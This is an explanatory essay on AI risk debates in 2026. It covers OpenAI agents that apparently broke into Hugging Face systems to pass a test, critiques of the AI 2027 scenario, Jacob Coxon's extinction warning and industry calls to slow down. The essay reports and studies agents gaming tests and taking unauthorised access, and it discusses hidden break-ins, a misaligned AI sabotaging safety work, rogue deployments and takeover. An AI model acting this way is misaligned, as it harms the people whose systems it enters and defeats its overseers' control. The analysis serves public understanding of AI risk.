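The two readings are also more compatible than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can limit an AI's power by restricting and monitoring it, and OpenAI's later tests suggest that such measures help a lot. Yet one of the world's leading AI companies didn't use them when testing a very capable model. So even someone who thinks the whole problem was bad engineering should worry about a company making the same mistake with a stronger model. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal",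 but that he expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point. Models are now capable enough, he said, for a failed test to cause real damage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, months before these events, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The attack fits the finding that systems were improving. It doesn't refute the finding that they lacked the abilities for a loss of control, since Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the agents once they noticed them.

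### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct test would be to rerun the same model under different conditions. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun every model involved and search its training data for similar behaviour. Investigators could also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour goes away. Finding that agents attacked outside systems only when their tasks were impossible and nobody was monitoring them would strongly support Khlaaf's explanation, whereas finding that they did it during ordinary work they could have finished honestly would strongly support Cotra's.

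OpenAI now rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and it isolates and monitors them more strictly. A long period without known break-ins, even as models became more capable, would be a good sign but not conclusive, because agents that had learned to hide their break-ins would produce the same record.

The agents in July took over computers to try to pass a test. It would be more revealing if an agent accepted a worse score to keep its access, or kept itself running after its task had ended, because that would be much harder to explain as an attempt to score well. OpenAI's records from 13 to 19 July are an obvious place to look for such behavior, but no outside investigator has reported on them.

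## Did the detail in AI 2027 make its warning more or less believable?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about an American company that builds superintelligence by the end of 2027 and loses control of it. The detail attracted a large audience and helped critics find mistakes, some of which the authors have corrected. But it also led many people to read one possible future as a prediction. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers would have found a vaguer version more or less convincing, so we have to judge from the text, the criticism and what has happened since.

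### The story and its two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, led *AI 2027*. He did most of the work with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In the preface, they admit that "much of this is guesswork" (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI that can do AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI's help. China steals its best model in February 2027, which narrows the United States' lead. In March, OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any of its engineers, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

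Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and cares very little about what people want. Researchers notice signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives then has to choose between continuing and slowing down.

In the "race" ending, they continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and officials come to trust this successor with almost everything. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and people keep control, partly through luck.

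*AI 2027* comes with separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI's goals and the speed of progress. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident.

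A few weeks after AI 2027 came out, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched one of the interviews. Members of the team had also given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland had expected much less attention. These figures show how far the story spread, but some of the visitors may not have been convinced by it.

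### Why extra detail can make a story feel likelier

Adding an event can't make a story more probable, because everything in the shorter version still has to happen, along with the added event. But people often judge the longer version more likely, a tendency psychologists call the conjunction effect.

In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group had been given a reason to expect a suspension, and its average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), even though an invasion of Poland was only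 one of many possible causes.

Here is a similar example with invented numbers for a story like *AI 2027*. Each event's probability assumes that the events above it have happened.

| Event | Probability of the event | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| It is misaligned | 50% | 10% |
| China had stolen an earlier version | 30% | 3% |
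| The AI kills most people with a biological weapon | 30% | 0.9% |

Someone who has read the whole story may find its ending more plausible than the bare claim in the second row, even though that claim is eleven times as likely. A critic would make the opposite mistake by concluding that there is little danger because the theft is improbable. Misaligned superhuman AI would still have a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, with or without a theft.

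The authors knew that their details were individually unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned, and then had to fill in the rest. He thinks they gave the exact goals they chose for the AI a 10% or 20% chance. In the race ending, the AI kills *all* humans, but Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would do this at less than 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

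A story that leaves out every unlikely event is also unrealistic. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is 67%. He thinks *AI 2027* may have been too calm for this reason, but acknowledges that each strange event in a story gives critics something to attack.

### What critics could do with the details

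The authors' main defence of the detail is that vague claims about the future are hard to criticise, while concrete ones force people to say where they disagree. The detail did draw an objection that nobody could have raised to the bare statement that AI might escape human control. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which runs much of the company's cybersecurity, doesn't notice it has been caught and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be bad at office politics, or that the committee might act out of its sight. But he said that readers who expected Agent-4 to talk its way out could count that as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

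AI 2027 estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help and about one year with it. Steve Newman argued that this hundredfold speedup would require nearly every part of the research to go faster, because if just 2% of it stayed at human speed, the whole could never go more than 50 times faster. AI Futures Project endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who said that by then AI would be better than people at every research task, so none would have to stay at human speed. Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power was the stronger objection.

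The authors also invited sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, which makes sense only if he is at least 89% sure. Yet he is also the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which shows that people can reject the scenario and still worry that AI is dangerous.

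However, Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario, and he found the alternatives that some people submitted less exciting than he had hoped. The defence is sound in principle, but most of the story's large audience presumably read it without seeing the objections.

### Fiction that looks like science?

*The “AI 2027” Scenario*, by Gary Marcus, makes the best-known case against the detail. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims made for language models, calls the scenario effective fiction that its authors made to look like science with interactive graphs, citations and a list of credentials. In his view, the story covers gaps in the argument by moving from technical questions to political drama, such as describing the president's reaction to Agent-3 when it needs to explain why anyone could build it.

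Marcus gets some support from Lifland, who acknowledged to AXRP that the team finished its forecasts of timelines and takeoff fairly late, when changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work. Those forecasts affected the spacing of some milestones, but mostly they explained what the authors already thought. Readers who saw the graphs beside the story could easily have assumed that the models produced the dates.

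Marcus is less fair when he dismisses the two breakthroughs behind Agent-3 as science-fiction jargon. One is "neuralese", which lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. The other has a model work on a problem at length, then trains a new version to reach the same answer quickly. *AI 2027* cites a 2024 paper in which Meta researchers tried the first idea, and says that the second produced AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at the board game Go.

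But showing that a technique exists doesn't show that it will transform AI in a particular month. AI 2027 said that, as far as its authors knew, no leading company had put neuralese into its best models. It also said that if AI keeps thinking in readable English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story should be more optimistic. In July 2026, METR could still read the thoughts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This doesn't refute the story, which doesn't introduce neuralese until March 2027, but it shows how much the story depends on one technical guess.

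Marcus also tries to calculate how unlikely the ending is. He supposes that it requires eight independent events and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. Multiplying them gives about 4 in 100 billion. This is the multiple-stage problem again, since the events aren't independent. If the first had a 5% chance and each later one had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the ending would be 1 in 2,560, which is ten million times higher. Both figures are also for one particular ending, in which human-like creatures sit in offices approving of everything the AI does, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the chance of an AI takeover.

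His better point is that readers remember the nightmare, though the supporting appendix shows only that superhuman coding *could* arrive by 2027. He calls the appendix thoughtful and its argument decent. He also worries that a plot about a race between the US and China will encourage people in both countries who want to race. Lifland hopes that people who come to AI safety through the scenario understand the danger more clearly than they would have from other sources. Both effects are possible, but neither man offers measurements of them.

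### The mistakes in the timelines model

The technical criticism was more damaging because it concerned the evidence rather than the storytelling. One of the models behind AI 2027 used METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and about every four months after that. The model projected it forward to the point where AI could do any coding job at a leading AI company.

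They gave a lot of weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.1 months and the one after that about 3.6. The total for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The first twenty doublings, which make the horizon a million times longer, take about 39.5 months. All later doublings combined take another 5.5 months. On this curve, AI reaches any level of ability in under four years, however weak it is at the start. Peter Johnson, who noticed the problem, said that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years.

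AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way and should have made clearer how strongly the curve influenced the results. But it said it had never meant the curve for very weak systems, and had relied more on a second model, which estimated the gaps between benchmark tests and real work. This explains why the curve fails for a sloth, but it doesn't show that 10% was the right figure for modern AI, and small changes to that figure move the date a lot.

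A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, then published a longer critique. Lifland told AXRP that he agreed with some of titotal's specific objections and changed the model because of them, but rejected the arguments against doing this kind of forecasting at all. Changes in July 2025 pushed back the model's median date for a superhuman coder by about 1.5 years. In December, the authors replaced the curve on the scenario's main graph because they had generated the original incorrectly.

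This episode both supports and undermines the case for detail. Outsiders found the errors because the authors had published their method and code, and the authors deserve credit for responding and correcting them. But the faulty graph had been online for eight months, while the scenario was getting much of its attention. Most readers who found the graph reassuringly scientific probably never saw the correction.

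### Was 2027 a prediction?

Many readers thought the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027, and some felt misled when they learned otherwise. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030.

A year can be the most likely one without being the median. Suppose you give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years and "never". Then 2027 is the most likely year, but you think there is a 75% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it.

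The AI Futures Project explained why possible delays push the median forecast later. A stock-market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest might each have a 30% chance of slowing AI down. Each one probably won't happen, so a story built from likely events leaves them all out. But if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one will happen.

The authors are partly responsible for the confusion. Their opening describes the scenario as "our best guess", and few people would realise that this meant the most likely year for AGI to arrive, rather than the date by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. They did not add the clarification now near the top until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published another post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. Journalists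 had also been attributing figures to the better-known Kokotajlo, even though the label beside the graphs identified them as Lifland's.

### How the forecasts have done so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. One of the slower areas was SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, where they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025.

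In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take about 49 months and arrive in May 2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. Allowing for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog, apparently one of the authors, argues that the grade may be too harsh on one point. A METR study published after *AI 2027* found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, which suggested that the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. AI's usefulness did grow over the year, but from a lower starting point, so the prediction may have matched the trend better than the grade suggests. In July 2026 the authors revised the 65% figure upward.

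A result of 65% is respectable for a detailed forecast of a fast-moving technology, even though the authors graded it themselves. However, it covers only the easiest part of the forecast. *AI 2027* based its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and the authors warned that their uncertainty grows substantially after that. Getting those years roughly right is evidence that they understand the trends, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will plot against its developers or how a government committee would respond.

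The AI 2027 group's own forecasts moved later and then earlier. In the AXRP interview, which was published in August 2026 but seems to date from before April, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to about 2030, while his own was 2035. Lifland was already thinking of moving his to 2034 because of Claude Opus 4.6 and the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding tool, and in April the group did move its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

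### What the date in the title costs

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and a shift of two years is small when the uncertainty covers decades. But a famous title is hard to change. Whenever the authors revise their forecast, it is easy for people to say they have backed down, and if 2028 begins without AGI, the title will look like a failed prediction.

If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, the damage to the authors' credibility will depend on what people think they claimed. Someone might start out trusting Kokotajlo and a sceptic equally, when Kokotajlo gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by then and the sceptic gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, this person's trust should shift only slightly, from 50–50 to about 45–55 in the sceptic's favour. But if they believed Kokotajlo was 90% sure, it should shift to about 9–91. The title AI 2027 makes the second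 reading more natural, so an uneventful 2027 could discredit the authors much more than their actual forecasts justify.

Lifland believes the date in the title helped persuade many people that AGI could arrive soon, which was the team's main message, though he says it also made people focus on timelines more than the team expected. A vaguer title would have been safer but much easier to ignore. The group's newest project is called *AI 2040*, so it seems to have decided that the benefits of naming a year outweigh the drawbacks.

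### Where the authors agree with their opponents

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) begins with their differences. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within the next decade, with progress accelerating sharply around the time that AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady economic growth, like that from other innovations.

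The two sides are much closer on the next few years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will remain a fairly normal tool until "strong AGI" arrives, if it ever does. They think AI will probably get near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, but that this won't mean it can do the corresponding jobs. They expect rare but persistent errors to keep AI failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029, and to keep it unsuitable where mistakes are unacceptable. The two sides also share many policy priorities.

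A reader who can't check either side's models has good reason to take these points seriously, because people who disagree about almost everything else have signed them. But they were able to sign partly because the agreement covers only the period before strong AGI. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to overturn any argument about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their guide on AI as Normal Technology, explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. If AI is still making mistakes in routine office work in 2028, neither side will have to change its mind. They would learn more from how the pace of progress changes once AI does most of the research.

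## Why did insiders split over Jacob Coxon's warning?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, some colleagues replied that he had only said in public what they already said to one another. Other people in the industry laughed. Hardly anyone on either side thought the idea was new, but they disagreed about how seriously to take a warning from someone who can't explain how the harm would happen.

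### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private. The post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune.

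Coxon was more careful in interviews. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart us to that degree. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. Losing control and dying are different events, so the two dates don't conflict, though many people will have seen only one of them.

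Coxon worked at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it might cut corners as the pressure grew. So he is a good witness to what his colleagues say and fear, but he wasn't reporting misconduct he had seen at Anthropic.

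Other researchers had already left over similar worries. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Coxon's post may have spread further because it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and because people still working at Anthropic publicly backed him.

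### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He said current models are not an extinction threat and Anthropic is trying its best. But he also said the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one.

Samuel Marks works at Anthropic on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Writing in a personal capacity (LBC, *'They're gambling with our lives'*), he said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned (quoted in TechCentral.ie, *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*).

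The New York Times saw some of Anthropic's internal messages and quoted them in an article that also ran in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. Another was glad that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". The newspaper spoke to a dozen employees at several companies, and six of its sources said some workers were urging top executives to pause development.

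Some people at rival companies were worried too. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. He wasn't sure of the answer, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

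### The insiders who laughed

The BBC found that people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind reacted very differently. Some answered questions about the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi, an Albanian news site that retold the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon at the company thought the new alarm was exaggerated, because it came with so little detail or evidence.

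Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, explained that people laughed partly because the warnings were old. Employees of AI companies had not suddenly realised the week before that AI might kill everyone. The Anthropic employee wrote almost exactly the same thing in the company chat. One group saw the years of private discussion as a reason to finally tell the public, while the other thought this history made the sudden panic seem absurd.

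People's jobs alone don't explain the split. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, but Jain had also founded an AI safety company that summer. He told the BBC that there are concrete dangers to prevent, such as users and hackers getting around a model's restrictions. He thinks experts' opinions are much more nuanced than the public argument.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain, but a weaker one to Hubinger, whose estimate of a little above 10% already allows for a good chance that AI never pursues such goals.

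### What can insiders tell us?

Coxon made a claim about what AI developers believe, but many people heard it as a claim about what AI will do. Hubinger's and Marks's statements and the internal messages are strong evidence that some developers sincerely believe it. The BBC's interviews show that not all of them do. We can't tell from either group how common the belief is, because both are small and consist of people who were willing to talk.

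Palisade Research's twelve interviews, published on its site frominside.ai, don't settle this either, because they over-represent safety staff, as Palisade admits. They can help us understand why some insiders are afraid, but to learn how many are, someone would have to ask a random sample of each company's staff the same question and promise them anonymity.

Even a majority might be wrong. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have failed. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, gave CNN a possible reason. He thinks making a computer do something new is such a profound experience that it tempts people to expect limitless progress.

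Lin may be right about the feeling, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular forecast is wrong. Insiders do know some things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave. They have much less of an advantage on the questions of whether a superintelligence would want to kill people or could build a weapon, because nobody has a superintelligence to study. Marks's remark about senior staff is also hard to interpret. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more, or because people who were already worried were more likely to join Anthropic in its early days.

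### The missing mechanism

Coxon mentioned that AI agents might make and use biological weapons, but according to Mesazhi he didn't explain how. He later admitted that he found specific scenarios very hard to convey. (A headline in Bored Panda's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could End Humanity* attributes five such scenarios to a former Anthropic researcher, presumably Coxon.) Forlini complained instead that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do. This seems a little unfair, since he had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

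Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the lack of detail makes the warning unscientific. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would prove them wrong, or they become like religious arguments. The CNN story, carried by Scripps News, compares the warning with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars within five to seven years. We can check that promise by asking whether Musk has a lander or a vehicle that could get there, and he has neither.

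Coxon's sentence does fail Khlaaf's test. If everyone is alive in 2031, he could still say that AI *could* have killed us, and if AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to check his claim.

But engineers estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened. In the nuclear industry, whose strict standards Khlaaf praises, they measure how often pumps and valves fail and work out which combinations of failures would make a particular reactor melt down. Parts of the argument about AI can be tested in a similar way. Researchers can check whether agents take access that nobody gave them, and the July attack was fairly clear evidence that they do. Researchers can also check whether agents can stay hidden from people who are looking for them, and whether an AI can guide a laboratory to a working virus, ideally using a harmless one for the test.

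In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) goes too far in saying that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. By Anthropic's own count, its models already lead a share of research. That doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is coming, but it is evidence that part of the self-improvement loop exists.

### Losing to a stronger player

Advocates' standard answer to the demand for a mechanism is that you can be confident of losing at chess to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat you. If you could predict all the moves, you would play just as well. Yudkowsky has made this argument since at least 2008, with the world champion Garry Kasparov as his example. Soares similarly told CNN that a self-improving AI would find strategies beyond human imagination, so the details of any one method are irrelevant.

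The argument is correct about chess, where we have a record of thousands of games. Under the standard rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 91%

We can calculate this without knowing any of the moves, but only because both players have ratings from earlier games. We have no such ratings for a superintelligence and humanity.

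Chess players also start with equal pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and one pawn would lose to a competent amateur with a full set. An AI might start with no laboratory, no factories and no legal right to own anything, and we don't know how far intelligence could make up for that. The comparison also assumes that the AI exists and is working against us, which Fraser and many others doubt. So it is a good answer to people who think a danger can't be real unless someone can describe it in advance, but it does little to show how large the danger is.

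Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor, called this kind of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He told CNN it was fine in conversation or perhaps a debate, but that laws and regulations need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* fiction after it supplied dates, a plot and a method of killing, while critics called Coxon's warning empty for giving almost no details. The two criticisms are compatible, though advocates could fairly complain that they can't win. Even a detailed story can give no good reason to expect one event to lead to the next, and a one-sentence warning leaves those reasons out too.

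Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, suggests that a credible forecast would define the event, since a major cyberattack isn't extinction. It would include separate arguments that dangerous systems will exist by the predicted date, that someone will deploy them, and that they will defeat the safeguards and then kill everyone. It would also include the observations that would change the forecast.

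Some warnings are already easier to test. Ajeya Cotra predicted that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. Dario Amodei warned on 12 September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months by linking hijacked computers. Both outcomes are far less dramatic than extinction, and we can learn something if the predictions turn out to be wrong. Advocates could publish a series of such predictions and say how much each result would raise or lower their fear of the final outcome.

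### Do personal percentages help?

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the panic began when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. "Calculate" overstates the rigor of these estimates. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* accepts that the researchers' fears are sincere, but calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage only makes guesswork look mathematical.

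Giving a number still has some value, because Coxon's "could" might mean a chance of one in a million or of 90%. Without Hubinger's figure, he and Soares would sound as if they agreed. Soares told CNN that everyone dying is the most likely outcome, whereas Hubinger's figure suggests that he thinks we will probably survive the decade.

A number also makes it easier to notice when people are making different claims. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Coxon's warning covers a little over four. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably expects the risk to rise as AI improves, which would make the figure for 2030 even lower. His support for Coxon therefore doesn't mean he thinks extinction by 2030 is likely.

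We can't check the number. We can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days when they gave a 10% chance, but humanity can go extinct only once. Suppose you equally trusted someone who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and someone who put it at 0.1%. If humanity survived the decade, your trust should shift only slightly, to about 47–53 in favor of the lower estimate.

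When several people give the same figure, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. If five colleagues have read and discussed the same essays, their estimates are closer to one opinion than to five. The figures also change as people repeat them. Jones complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers", but he turns Hubinger's "greater than 10%" into "a 10% chance".

A percentage is most useful when its author shows how they arrived at it, as Carlsmith did with his six steps. Readers who rejected one step could work out how that changed the estimate. Hubinger's post didn't break its number down this way, so whether readers accepted it would mostly depend on whether they trusted him.

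### How much evidence should a warning need?

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that a warning of catastrophe can deserve investigation even if there is little evidence for it. If someone smells gas in a school, for example, the head sends for an engineer without waiting for proof of a leak.

Rough arithmetic shows that Hubinger's fears are worth investigating whether or not his figure is right. If AI had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion of us, that would still amount to 83,000 deaths on average. An investigation with a 1% chance of finding a way to prevent the catastrophe would save 830 lives on average, which would justify spending a great deal of money.

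Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that this sort of calculation can easily lead to excessive measures. Almost any sacrifice seems acceptable if it might prevent extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of how likely it is.

This is a good argument against taking drastic action on a tiny probability, but it doesn't count against Price. A 1 in 100,000 risk, equivalent to 83,000 deaths, wouldn't justify a long ban on better AI, because the ban might cause more deaths than that by delaying new medicines. A 10% risk, equivalent to 830 million deaths, might well justify one. Governments can start an investigation without knowing which figure is closer to the truth, but they need a much better estimate of the risk before they impose a ban.

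The same article gives an example of scientists investigating a risk before deciding what to do. In 1942, physicists working on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction throughout the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945. When they began, the physicists had no evidence that the atmosphere would ignite, but a possible mechanism gave them reason to check.

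They also had equations that could answer the question. AI researchers have nothing comparable for predicting what a superintelligence would want, so an equally serious investigation might end without a clear answer. Coxon would pause work on making models more capable in the meantime. Someone who shares Fraser's doubts could agree to the investigation and still think there is far too little evidence for a ban.

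## How have industry leaders responded to takeover scenarios?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed a call to slow AI down, though they didn't all mean the same thing by it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump rejected the idea. By early December some companies had delayed models or let in outside evaluators, but no new law required any of them to slow down.

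### How Amodei came to want a slowdown

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. The statement, like AI Impacts' survey question, covered misuse by terrorists as well as an AI takeover, so we can infer little from their signatures about what the three men thought of takeover scenarios.

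In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He wrote that they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable.

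In July he and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. According to the letter, competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

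By 12 September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. By his account, events changed his mind, rather than the kind of takeover stories that had circulated for years.

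He did include a small scenario of his own. He warned that a swarm of agents about as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, might soon take over "the entire internet" and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Business Today softened this to control across "parts of the internet", whereas news reports about the surveys of researchers tended to make the results more frightening.

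Like Coxon, Amodei wrote only about what AI *could* do, so a year without such an attack wouldn't prove him wrong. Someone would have to test the agents on an isolated network to find out whether they could carry one out.

Amodei also explained why he saw little point in a pause in 2023. The models were too weak to act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but he also says slower progress would give the public more time to decide how to use AI, and that time would have been useful in 2023 too.

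### What the others agreed to

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Elon Musk's full reply: "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and, like Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Hassabis called Amodei's essay a step towards the right path but said the details needed work.

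Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do little to prevent the takeovers that people in the field describe. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gains its influence inside the company that built it, and the hidden rogue deployments that worry Ajeya Cotra would also start inside an AI company. Keeping a model from the public makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but the company would still use it for its own research.

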